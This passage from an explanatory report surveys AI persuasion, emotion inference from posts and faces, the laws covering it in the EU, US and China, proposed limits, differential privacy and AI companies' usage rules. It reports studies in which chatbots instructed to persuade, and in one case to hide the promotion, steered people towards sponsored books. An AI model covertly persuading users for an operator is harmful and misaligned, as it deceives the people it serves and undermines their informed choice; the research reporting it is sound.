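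The advantage seems to come from the volume of claims, which a model can produce without reading anyone's mood. A model made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and when the researchers limited it to the speed and length of a human's messages, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

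When the researchers contacted participants again, usually about ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations had disappeared. Participants were also paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A campaign would struggle to hold the attention of people scrolling on their phones for that long. An advertiser, however, may need only a few minutes, and the effect only has to last until the sale.

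Companies are now bringing adverts to chatbots, which people already choose to talk to. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's chats with its AI assistant to help choose the adverts they see, and OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026. People often tell a chatbot that they are lonely or worried about money, so a company that wanted to target those feelings would have to guess less than one that infers them from faces.

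*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the best test of selling through a chatbot. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. One fifth of the books, picked at random, were "sponsored". For each participant, the researchers calculated the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no promotion. The last column of the table gives the average.

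| How the shop promoted the sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

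The persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, to 61%, and the labels made no statistically significant difference. Participants made a real choice, but the stakes were low. Only about a third kept their book when Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead, and most people would presumably be harder to persuade about a mortgage. The experiment also didn't test the effect of mood. A chatbot that detected sadness and responded to it might raise the share above 61%, or good descriptions of books might work equally well on everyone.

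### From 53 sales to an election

Defenders and critics of targeting both like to multiply a small effect by a large audience. The beauty campaign shows how this works. Matched adverts led to 238 purchases among 1,576,505 people, or 151 per million. Mismatched adverts led to 152 purchases among 1,553,488 people, or 98 per million. The gain from matching was therefore 53 purchases per million people:

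extra purchases = millions of people reached × (151 − 98)

A campaign that reached 20 million people would sell about 1,060 more items if its adverts matched the audience's personality. Allowing for chance, Matz and colleagues' results are compatible with an increase of about 490 to 1,760. That gain is valuable to the retailer. Adverts designed for introverts cost £7.80 per sale when shown to a matching audience and £10.41 when they weren't.

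The figure of 1,060 extra sales may overstate the retailer's gain, because it comes from a comparison with mismatched adverts, which may have put some people off. If a matched advert beat an ordinary one by 15%, as it did for the puzzle game, the gain would be nearer 400 sales. Some of those customers might have bought the same thing a week later anyway, and a rival using the same method could win others back.

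In an election, the location of the votes also matters. Suppose targeted political adverts switched votes at the same rate of 53 per million, which nobody has shown. Among 20 million voters across the United States, they would switch about 1,060. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Each switched vote changes the margin by two, so 1,060 would have been more than enough if they had all been in Florida. If they had been spread evenly across the country, only about 60 would have been in Florida, changing the margin by about 120, and the other side's adverts might have cancelled those too.

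To show that targeting decided an election, researchers would need to measure its effect on voters in the places that decided the result and subtract the opposing campaign's effect. The earlier example of one changed vote in 200 assumed an effect almost a hundred times as large as 53 per million. Long conversations with a persuasive AI could conceivably have an effect that large, but there is no good evidence that adverts timed to people's moods do.

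### The people an average hides

A small average effect can also include serious harm to a few people. If the casino in the earlier example sent free bets to a million people and their losses rose by an average of 10 pence, the total would be £100,000. If all of that came from 1,000 people with a gambling problem, they would each lose an extra £100 on average. Matz and colleagues warned in 2017 that casino adverts could be aimed at people whose traits are associated with pathological gambling. They added that the same method could direct people with early signs of depression towards professional help.

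Kim and colleagues argue that research on political adverts has the same weakness. They cite a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no effect on average but did affect particular groups. Results for groups can also mislead, because a researcher who checks enough groups will find a difference in one by chance. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues chose 49 groups in advance, and the AI clearly outperformed humans in 45 of them. That suggests its influence doesn't depend on finding a few susceptible people. But the participants had volunteered for paid surveys, which people in a mental health crisis are unlikely to do.

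Sales are also the wrong measure of some harms. If a girl deletes a selfie and then sees an advert for a beauty product, she may feel worse about her face whether or not she buys anything. An advertiser who compared sales from that advert with those from an ordinary one might conclude that the targeting had no effect.

To test emotional targeting directly, researchers would first estimate everyone's mood. Then, within both the group that seemed sad and the group that seemed content, they would randomly show each person either an advert designed for sad people or an ordinary one. If the special advert did better only among the sad, targeting by mood would have made the advertising more effective. Researchers could do this ethically with adverts for a walking club, for example, counting how many people joined and asking participants afterwards how they felt. But to have an 80% chance of detecting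 a difference as small as the one in the beauty campaign, they would need roughly 700,000 people for each advert. Few organisations other than the platforms can reach that many people and also estimate their moods.

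## What the law covers now

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on software that reads emotions, but they apply only when the software analyzes people's bodies, so the Act hardly covers emotion maps made from posts. A police force can avoid these rules by measuring a district's anger from what residents write instead of filming their faces.

### What counts as emotion recognition

Under Article 3(39) of the Act, emotion recognition systems are AI systems meant to identify or infer the "emotions or intentions of natural persons" from their biometric data. Natural persons are human beings, as opposed to companies. Biometric data can come from a person's face, voice, heartbeat, gait or typing rhythm.

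When regulators apply this definition, they will probably follow the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The European Commission interprets "emotion" broadly, so a company can't escape the rules by calling anger an attitude. Physical states such as pain and tiredness don't count. Using a camera to check whether a lorry driver is falling asleep therefore isn't emotion recognition. Software that counts how often a newsreader smiles isn't emotion recognition either, unless it also infers that the newsreader is happy.

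Suppose two programs look for anger in the same complaint to a bank, one by analysing how the customer typed and the other by analysing the words. Under the law, only the first is emotion recognition, even if the second is right far more often.

Lawyers disagree about whether data must be able to identify someone to count as biometric data under the EU's AI Act. The Act's own definition doesn't require this, but the EU's general data protection law does, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that recital 14 of the Act ties the term to that law. If a court followed the recital strictly, the rules would not cover many cameras that read emotions without recognising anyone.

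### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. The European Commission interprets the workplace ban as covering job applicants, volunteers and employees on probation. A call centre may not use voice software to track whether its staff sound angry, but it may track whether its customers do. A school may not require pupils to use a language app that reads their emotions, although they could choose to use the same app at home. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

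The Act makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but the European Commission interprets these exceptions narrowly. An employer can't use them to monitor workers for general stress or burnout, or to protect property from theft. An employer could measure the anxiety of someone handling dangerous chemicals, but couldn't use the results to judge that person's work.

The European Commission also allows emotion recognition for staff training if the results are not shared with the personnel department and can't affect anyone's job. An employee would find it hard to check that a manager had followed these conditions.

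The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban mentions emotions but not intentions. It is therefore unclear whether an employer may analyse faces on video calls to guess who is about to resign. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers intentions too.

Software that analyzes only the text of workplace chat falls outside the ban. It may still count as high-risk under the Act's separate heading for systems that monitor and evaluate workers.

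People who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, have stronger protection. The EU's platform work directive forbids those platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. The ban isn't limited to biometric data, so it also covers what a courier types to a dispatcher.

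### High-risk systems

Elsewhere, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Companies that sell such systems will have to manage the risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible, among other duties. Examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture", call-centre software that detects customers' anger, and smartwatches that track their owners' moods.

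These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. The amending law also clarified an exemption for older products. A company that has lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before that date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

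Systems meant for public authorities must meet the high-risk duties by 2 August 2030, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A police force that buys an emotion-reading camera in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before those duties apply. A private stadium could buy the same unchanged model in 2031 without the duties ever applying.

### The duty to tell people

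Under the EU AI Act, anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally must tell the people exposed to it that it is in use. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Until December 2027, it is the Act's main rule specific to emotion recognition outside work and education.

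In those guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explains that the duty covers recorded material as well as live analysis. People must get the information by the time they are first exposed to the system. A computer game could show a pop-up before play begins, and a shop could put a notice at the entrance. The AI Act doesn't require the notice to give the reason for reading people's emotions, although data protection law does. Shoppers who read the notice can leave, but commuters may be unable to avoid a system used on their only route to work.

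The duty to give notice doesn't apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, provided there are safeguards for people's rights. The European Commission thinks the rules on police's general powers can be enough to exempt emotion recognition, although for the other transparency duties in the same article it thinks police need a law that explicitly authorises secret use. So the people with the most reason to want a notice, such as protesters filmed by police, may not get one.

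### Posts and crowds

The European Commission says the ban does not cover, for example, a system that looks for emotion in the wording of an article in order to describe its style or tone, because such a system "is not based on biometric data".

Elsewhere in the same guidelines, the European Commission excludes all systems that infer emotions or sentiments without biometric data. This broader exclusion matters because the example about an article's tone would be weak evidence about systems that judge the mood of a city. The high-risk category and the duty to inform depend on the same definition, so they don't cover systems that don't use biometric data either. Both the London map of angry tweets and the daily sentiment counts that ICE wanted would have fallen outside all the Act's emotion rules.

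If a map-maker also analysed the faces in people's selfies or the voices in their videos, that part of the work would use biometric data, and different rules would apply. A multimodal model makes this easy to do, and the map-maker might not notice the legal difference.

Crowds are harder to classify because the definition refers to the emotions of natural persons. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks it covers individuals but not groups. The European Commission accepted in 2025 that a crowd-control system can analyse "the general noise and mood level" of a place without inferring any particular person's emotions. A system that looks for many angry faces does infer individual emotions, because it has to judge each face.

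In its 2026 draft, the European Commission applied this reasoning to cameras used at a concert to direct more security staff to wherever the audience is becoming aggressive. It classed them as high-risk because they screen individual participants to assess the mood of the audience. The rules still cover a system that averages the results afterwards.

The Commission's examples don't settle whether giving a multimodal model a photograph of a whole crowd and asking how angry the crowd looks counts as emotion recognition. This case falls between a noise meter and a face-by-face count. The model might never produce a score for any one face, although it would presumably use the faces to answer.

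### Manipulation, social scoring and crime prediction

Some of the Act's other bans apply to text as well as faces, so they could cover part of what the emotion rules miss.

The ban on harmful manipulation applies when an AI system uses hidden, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. In a related example of manipulation from the European Commission, an advertiser secretly reads shoppers' emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The ban would allow even this if the likely harm were small. It also allows a music service to recommend songs that suit a listener's mood, as long as the service avoids pushing too many depressing ones.

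A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Sadness isn't on that list. The casino in the earlier example, which sends free bets to people whose posts have turned hopeless, would probably break one of these bans. The company that advertises taxis at angry bus stops almost certainly wouldn't. A regulator can act before anyone is harmed, but it has to show a plausible link between the technique and the potential harm.

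The ban on social scoring is relevant because it covers groups as well as individuals. It applies to systems that evaluate people over time by their behaviour or characteristics, if the score leads to worse treatment that is either in an unrelated part of life or out of proportion to what they did. A city that used months of angry posts to decide which residents should lose a housing benefit would very likely break this rule.

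Sending extra patrols to an angry district is a harder case. The European Commission says that treatment can be unfavourable without causing any particular damage, and that being singled out for inspection can qualify. But it allows police to score people's behaviour when the data is relevant to fighting crime and the consequences are justified and proportionate. A police force would argue that patrols protect residents, and a court might well agree.

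The ban on crime prediction helps even less. It covers systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The European Commission says predictions about places generally fall outside the ban, and gives the example of a map that scores areas of a city by risk of crime to help police decide where to patrol. Police would use an emotion map in much the same way.

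The ban would apply, however, if police used software to rate a resident as a likely offender solely from a profile that included living in a district mapped as angry. It wouldn't apply if the software only helped an officer assess facts directly linked to a crime, such as a specific threat. The ban also covers only criminal offences, so police might be free to predict who will attend an unauthorised protest in countries where joining one is an administrative offence. However, EU courts can treat an offence as criminal even if national law classifies it as administrative.

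The Act also restricts police use of live facial recognition to identify people in public places. For recorded footage, it forbids police from scanning every face at a demonstration without a specific suspect, to use the European Commission's example. That rule takes effect in December 2027, along with other high-risk duties.

These bans do not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. A company that sells the same product to the police and an intelligence service must follow the Act, but the intelligence service can still use it for national security. This exemption could matter a good deal because governments disagree about how much protest policing counts as national security.

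### Data protection and the Budapest Bank case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers text as well as faces. A public post is still personal data if someone can link it to its author, so a company that scores the post for emotion needs a legal basis, such as the author's consent or a legitimate interest that the author's rights don't outweigh. A map that shows only averages over large groups may contain no personal data, but the table of scored posts behind it usually does.

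Hungary's data protection authority used the GDPR against emotion recognition in 2022, before the AI Act became law. Budapest Bank had used AI to analyse recorded customer-service calls, including the emotions of customers and staff. The bank used the results to help decide which unhappy customers to call back. The authority fined it 250 million forints, roughly €650,000, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in the recordings.

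According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and didn't rely on the special rules for biometric data. It also required the bank to consider employees' interests separately because they depend on their employer. The same reasoning could apply to a company that reads emotions from customers' emails, so the GDPR is a better defence against text analysis than the AI Act.

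The decision dealt with a bank that knew whose calls it was analysing. A map-maker with millions of public posts might instead argue that contacting every author would take disproportionate effort, which the GDPR accepts in some cases as a reason not to inform people individually. University researchers also get more freedom to reuse data if they have safeguards.

Police follow a separate EU directive on data protection. A post attacking the government reveals the writer's political opinions, which the directive treats as sensitive. Police may process such data only when strictly necessary, even if the writer has made it public. This requirement is probably the strongest legal objection in Europe to a police map of political anger, because a force that could learn what residents want from an anonymous survey would struggle to show that it had to score their posts.

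### Advertising rules in the EU

The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from using profiling to target adverts at users they are reasonably certain are minors. It also bars them from targeting adverts at adults using profiling based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions.

Emotions aren't on the list of sensitive data. A platform that inferred a user was depressed and chose adverts accordingly would be using health data, which the rule forbids, but the rule might not apply if the platform inferred only that the user was having a bad day. The software often can't distinguish depression from a bad day, and the advertiser may not need it to.

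Stricter rules have applied to political adverts since October 2025. According to the European Commission's summary, anyone who targets political adverts online may use only personal data collected from the person concerned, with that person's explicit consent. They may not use sensitive data to profile people or target anyone more than a year below voting age. A campaign that collected voters' posts and sent frightening adverts to anxious voters would therefore break the law, even if the adverts changed no votes. The campaign could still show everyone the same advert, or use a district map to decide where to put up posters.

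### Exports

Regulation 2021/821, the EU's law on dual-use exports, controls "cyber-surveillance items". These are products specially designed for covert surveillance of people by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. The EU keeps a list of products that always need an export licence. For other surveillance products, a company needs a licence if its government warns that they may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the company's own checks reveal such a purpose, it must notify the government, which decides whether to require a licence.

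In guidelines published in October 2024, the Commission said that facial and emotion recognition aren't automatically covered because they have many other uses. They could be covered if they can monitor or analyse stored video, but exporters must still ask whether the maker specially designed them for covert surveillance.

The condition that a tool be specially designed for covert surveillance doesn't suit emotion maps. A sentiment tool designed for marketing departments doesn't meet it, and the EU regulation treats purely commercial uses such as marketing as generally low-risk. Yet a foreign interior ministry could use the same tool to follow criticism of the government. EU controls also don't affect Chinese exporters, and a licence requirement can do little about free models that anyone can download.

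### The United States

American law restricts what the government may do to people for their opinions more than it restricts finding out what those opinions are. The First Amendment protects most political speech, even when it is angry, but not true threats. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must prove that the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the words as threatening. Emotion software does little to show whether a speaker was aware of that risk.

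The monitoring itself is much harder to challenge. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people sued over the US Army's surveillance of lawful political activity, arguing that it discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they couldn't sue merely because the programme's existence discouraged them. They had to show a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one. Someone who stops posting because the police have a map of angry districts would face the same obstacle, though someone whom agents had threatened over an email would have a better case.

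The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but courts have generally not treated reading public posts as a search. The amount of data collected can affect whether something counts as a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's phone location records. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore programme that photographed the city from the air and let police trace people's movements. Lawyers could argue that years of scored posts reveal just as much about someone, but people choose to publish their posts, unlike their phone location records.

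The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a law or the person expressly authorises it, or the record is relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity. An agency that kept a table of named critics and their sentiment scores would need one of these exceptions.

The law enforcement exception is wide, and courts disagree about how long it lasts. A federal appeals court in California ruled in 2019 that the FBI had to delete a memo about an anti-war website because keeping it no longer served an authorised law enforcement purpose. An earlier ruling in Washington had allowed the FBI to keep records that were relevant when it collected them. The Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents, doesn't bind city or state police, and barely applies to maps that don't name people.

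Illinois has one of the strictest state biometric privacy laws. It requires companies to get written consent before collecting a fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of face geometry, and lets people sue companies that don't. It exempts state and local government. In a 2024 case against Meta, a federal appeals court held that the law doesn't cover face data that can't identify anyone. A shop camera that labels a face as angry and immediately discards the measurements might therefore not be covered.

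No US federal law specifically bans emotion recognition at work, though California has moved to do so. A 1988 federal law stops most private employers from using lie detectors, which it defines to include voice stress analysers that judge whether someone is honest. In most states, a call centre can therefore monitor employees' voices for anger, though generally not for signs of lying.

Advertisers face no general federal ban on choosing adverts by people's moods. But the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as a company promising not to read users' emotions and then doing so.

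### China

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published unusually specific draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally, such as companion chatbots. The draft would forbid setting "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions. It would also require companies to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to step in when someone appears to be in extreme distress.

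The draft could protect a lonely user from a manipulative chatbot, but it would also require the company to monitor how that user feels. It covers services offered to the public, so it wouldn't restrict a public-opinion monitoring system that only officials use.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, applies to state bodies as well as companies. State bodies must stay within their legal powers and collect no more than their duties require. They must also inform the people whose data they collect, unless this would interfere with those duties, an exception that police could easily invoke. If a state body breaks these rules, the law mostly leaves it to higher-ranking officials or the relevant regulators to correct it. If they don't, residents have little hope of help from the courts.

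China's rules do more to limit what companies can learn about their customers than what the police can learn about protesters. Companies need separate consent to process most biometric data, and if they use automated systems to target marketing, they must offer an option that isn't based on personal characteristics. The law allows cameras in public places when public security requires them and clear signs mark them.

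### Four cases compared

In the table, the police map is assumed to use public posts and show only district averages, and the crowd camera is assumed to score individual faces without identifying them. The advertiser infers users' moods from their posts, and the employer analyses the voices of its call-centre staff for anger.

| Case | EU AI Act | Other EU law | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
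| Police map built from posts | Outside the emotion rules; predicting crime by place is generally allowed | Police must show strict necessity to process political opinions | Usually legal; hard to challenge without a specific harm | Privacy law applies, with broad exceptions for official duties |
| Crowd camera | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027, later or never for some older models; notice already required, except for permitted police use | Data protection law applies | No specific federal ban; Illinois exempts state and local government | Allowed where public security requires it, with signs |
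| Mood-based advertisement | Banned if it manipulates people or exploits certain vulnerabilities in a way likely to cause significant harm | Platforms may not profile known minors or use sensitive data; political adverts need explicit consent | No general federal ban; regulators can act against deception | Users must have an option without personal targeting |
| Employer's voice monitor | Banned since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons | Budapest Bank had to stop under the GDPR | Most private employers can't use it to detect lies; detecting anger is legal in most states | No specific ban; separate consent usually needed for biometric data |

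## Proposed limits and what each would stop

### Banning emotion recognition

A ban on emotion recognition would not affect most emotion maps unless it also covered text. ARTICLE 19's proposed total ban mainly targeted software that reads faces and voices. In a June 2021 joint opinion on the draft AI Act, the EU's data protection authorities called using AI to infer people's emotions "highly undesirable". They asked for a slightly narrower ban that would allow it only for specific health and research purposes, with safeguards.

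EPIC defines emotion recognition more broadly, counting text among the data it uses, along with video, sound and heart rates, and wants it banned in all contexts. Taken literally, the ban would cover the London map, ICE's plan to count negative posts, and aggression microphones in schools. It would also stop employers from using emotion recognition. EPIC reports that more than half of large American employers had adopted it by 2023.

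Companies would probably try to escape a ban by describing their products differently. EPIC gives the example of Retorio, which sells AI coaching for customer service staff and has argued that the AI Act doesn't apply because its software is simply "checking facial expressions". The software also suggests how other people might interpret those expressions. EPIC therefore wants the EU's ban to cover any system that has the effect of inferring emotion, whatever its maker calls it. Even that wording wouldn't cover the facial recognition that seems to have reduced protests, or the alarm that gave a day's notice of Chinese strikes, because the alarm only counted keywords.

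How much useful work a ban would stop depends on its exceptions. Without any, researchers couldn't use the mood of tweets to study overdoses, and a nursing home couldn't use a monitor that detects distress in dementia patients. EPIC opposes even the AI Act's medical and safety exceptions. It argues that a haulage company can prevent accidents without reading drivers' emotions, through limits on driving hours, compulsory breaks and sensors that detect swerving. That argument is reasonable for lorry drivers, but it doesn't address patients who can no longer say they are in pain.

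Exceptions can also allow the misuse a limit is meant to prevent. Schools bought the aggression microphones for safety, and police could give the same reason for almost any use. The data protection authorities' exception for health and research is narrower, but the Chinese laboratory building sentiment analysis in Uyghur and Tibetan is at a university, so it could call its work research. A research exception would need to depend on who will use the results.

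### Restricting police and other agencies

On 27 October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a limit on text analysis. It asked Congress to forbid law enforcement agencies from buying or using AI tools for "sentiment analysis across whole populations' online speech". The ban would apply to any agency that receives federal money, including the many local police departments that receive federal grants.

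This limit would stop a police force from mapping anger by district before a march. If the Brooklyn Park police department takes federal money, the limit would probably also stop it from using Zencity to track sentiment towards the police. That would be a small loss, because the department could survey residents instead.

Under this limit, police could still investigate a threat that someone reported, though they could object that they would miss others. Americans for Responsible Innovation distinguishes between tracing a suspect through public posts and scanning everyone, which flags people for their views rather than their actions. Anger is also a poor indicator of a threat.

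A bigger problem is that the proposal would ban mapping the public's emotions but still allow police to compile files on individuals. ICE's analysts could still search for named people's posts, and software that looked for threats without scoring tone might not count as sentiment analysis. The phrase "whole populations" is also vague. ICE wanted to count negative references to itself, and its lawyers could argue that the people who mention ICE are not a whole population. Congress could close this gap by requiring police to have a reason to look at an account before software scores it.

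Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) proposes a broader rule barring all US government agencies from using AI or facial recognition to spy on individuals or monitor their public social media posts. It mentions a Reuters report that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that AI would look for staff communications hostile to Donald Trump or Elon Musk. The agency called the report "categorically false". A ban limited to law enforcement would probably not cover an agency monitoring its own staff, or officials reviewing visas.

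Read literally, Brookings' rule might also stop a federal health agency from following rumours about vaccines. An exception for figures about groups would allow that work, but it would also allow the police map again. Congress would have to specify which agencies could use the exception and for what purposes.

### Checks on exports and vendors

ASPI's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* recommends that democratic governments restrict exports of "surveillance and opinion-shaping technologies" and require human-rights due diligence, particularly from vendors of sentiment analysis and tools for managing public opinion. Due diligence means finding out who a customer is and how they might use the product to harm people. ASPI also says governments should not buy opaque or politically filtered models and should protect researchers who test AI systems from lawsuits and threats.

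A European vendor would then have to ask why a foreign interior ministry wanted its marketing software. Current export controls mostly don't require this, because the software wasn't designed for covert surveillance. Vendors would also need to check again after the sale, since a city government could buy a tool to follow complaints about rubbish and later share it with the police. A company with fifty government contracts could manage these checks, but they would be much harder for one that sells thousands of subscriptions through a website.

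Despite these checks, the ministry could buy from a Chinese company or have its own programmers build the tool from a free model. ASPI's own research adds to this concern, since it shows that China is the largest exporter of AI surveillance and pays its universities to develop the language tools it needs. Still, a poor government with few programmers might end up with a worse tool and no help when it failed. The checks would also apply to sales within democracies, where ASPI warns that companies could follow the example of Chinese companies if they are guided only by profit.

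### Rules on buying, keeping and sharing

A warrant has to name a particular person, account or place and give a reason to search it. A judge could not properly issue one to map the anger of a whole city, so a warrant rule makes more sense when police sort the table by account or ask a platform for someone's name. It would have stopped the administrative subpoenas for the names of ICE's critics, unless a judge found probable cause. It would slow police down, although courts already let them act without a warrant when someone's life is in danger.

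The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has suggested a milder version. Congress would tell the Justice Department to write guidelines for state and local police, including when they need a warrant to use a particular AI capability. Guidelines are easier to adopt than a statute, but a later administration can rewrite them. Either version would have to cover purchases, because an agency that needs a warrant to demand data may be able to buy similar data from a broker. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to restrict such purchases, but the Senate did not.

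The Policing Project's *Our Framework* proposes a model state law on police use of AI. The law would give a state body the power to make rules, enforce them and run a programme of outside audits, with advice from experts in law, criminology, ethics and computer science. Such a body could require police to publish a register of their AI tools and to assess each tool's likely effects before buying it. For an emotion map, a useful assessment would list the error rates for each dialect, the size of the smallest group on the map, and who can open the data table behind the map.

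A register can name a tool and its purpose without revealing whom officers are looking for, so the objection police sometimes raise, that registers help criminals avoid detection, isn't a strong one. A more serious objection is that publicity may change nothing. ICE described its monitoring plans in a public document, journalists reported on them, and ICE still bought licences from Zignal Labs. An assessment has more force if the regulator can block the purchase.

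Deletion rules limit what an agency can do later. If police had to delete posts and scores after 30 days unless they belonged to an open investigation, officers couldn't search years of records of someone's anger once that person came to their attention. They could still download posts that remained online, but not ones that people had removed. The vendor would have to delete its copies too. The rule would hinder long-term health research, so lawmakers might let approved researchers keep data on separate systems.

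Those systems would need to keep health agencies' data from the police, and Singapore's experience shows why a promise isn't enough. In 2020, the government said it would use data from its COVID-19 app, TraceTogether, only for contact tracing. In January 2021, it acknowledged that police could demand the data for criminal investigations and had done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police access to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime.

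Keeping emotion maps from police would require a similar law from the start, separate storage, and a rule that courts won't accept evidence obtained by breaking that law. The law could let a health worker who comes across a plan to kill someone report the threat, much as many doctors can, without giving police access to everyone else's scores.

### Minimum group sizes and added noise

Map-makers can also limit what the map reveals. A minimum group size prevents them from publishing a score for three people on one street. But it doesn't prevent the subtraction described earlier, where the number of angry users on a block fell from 12 to 11 after a resident deleted her account.

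Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, makes this subtraction unreliable. The map-maker adds random noise to each figure so that no one person's data changes the result much. More exactly, take two versions of the table that differ only in one person's data, and any result the map might show. The chance of that result must satisfy

chance with one version ≤ e^ε × chance with the other version

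whichever version comes first. Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number that the map-maker chooses. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

If the map shows how many users on a block are angry, one person can change that count by at most 1. The map-maker can then meet the condition by adding noise with an average size of 1/ε, drawn from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. With ε = 0.5, the published count is off by 2 on average, so true counts of 12 and 11 might appear as 10 and 13.

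Suppose a neighbour knows how the software scored everyone else on the block and thinks there is a 50% chance that the resident was angry. Without noise, the neighbour could work out the answer from the map. With noise set at ε = 0.5, the map can multiply the odds by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the neighbour can be at most 62% sure.

This protection weakens as the map-maker publishes more figures, because the values of ε add up. A month of daily maps at 0.5 each gives a total of 15, and e^15 is over three million, so the guarantee is almost worthless. To keep the month's total at 0.5, the map-maker would have to raise the average noise from 2 to 60. That would make the map useless for a block of 40 users, but in a district with 10,000 users, including 2,000 angry users, it would change the published share of angry users by an average of only 0.6 percentage points.

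The noise would therefore have very little effect on a health department's figures for large districts, but it would swamp the results for villages and small minorities. The map-maker should also count people rather than posts. If one user could add 20 posts to the total, the noise would have to be 20 times as large.

Noise protects people only from those who see the finished map, because the map-maker still has the original table. If the resident's posts are public, her neighbour can also read them directly. Differential privacy is more useful when the data behind the map is private, such as survey answers or camera footage.

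Neither a minimum group size nor added noise stops anyone from targeting a whole group, because both are designed to keep the group's figure accurate. With or without the noise, police would see that about 20% of the district's 10,000 users were angry. They could then stop and search people throughout the district, including those who never post. A government could do the same with a map broken down by religion or language.

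The United States has done something like this with census figures. In 1942, the Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans by small area, in some cities down to the block. Even without names, the army could use these counts to find the streets where Japanese Americans lived and plan the forced removal of more than 100,000 people from the West Coast.

Protecting groups would require limits on what customers may do with a map, or on which groups it may show. Leaving race and language off the map would make some abuses harder, but it would also make it harder to discover that the software wrongly detects anger in African American English.

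### What AI companies forbid

Microsoft withdrew emotion inference from Azure Face, its face-analysis service, in June 2022. New customers lost access immediately and existing ones had a year to stop using it. The company cited privacy, the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, and doubts about whether the results hold across regions and groups of people. Biometric Update has since reported that Microsoft also bans emotion recognition in its Azure OpenAI service. These decisions made the technology less convenient to buy, but customers could turn to rivals such as Amazon, whose face-analysis service continued to label emotions.

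OpenAI's rule on emotions is narrower. As quoted by ConductAtlas, it forbids customers to use OpenAI's models to infer people's emotions at work or in education, unless there is a medical or safety need. A separate rule forbids classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including through profiling. An advertiser who used ChatGPT to find lonely people from their posts might break the profiling rule but not the emotion rule.

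Anthropic's *Usage Policy* extends the ban on inferring a person's emotions to all settings and beyond biometric data, with the same two exceptions. Anthropic also forbids using its models for predictive policing, unmasking anonymous people to harass or surveil them, or finding content that a government wants to censor. Gizmodo describes a report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by these restrictions.

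However, Anthropic allows "aggregated or anonymized analysis" if the customer doesn't use it for a forbidden purpose. A health department could apparently use Anthropic's models to map a city's distress, but a police force couldn't use the same map to predict crime. The requests to the model might look identical, so the company would often have to rely on what the customer told it. Anthropic may also agree to different terms with government customers if it thinks the safeguards are adequate.

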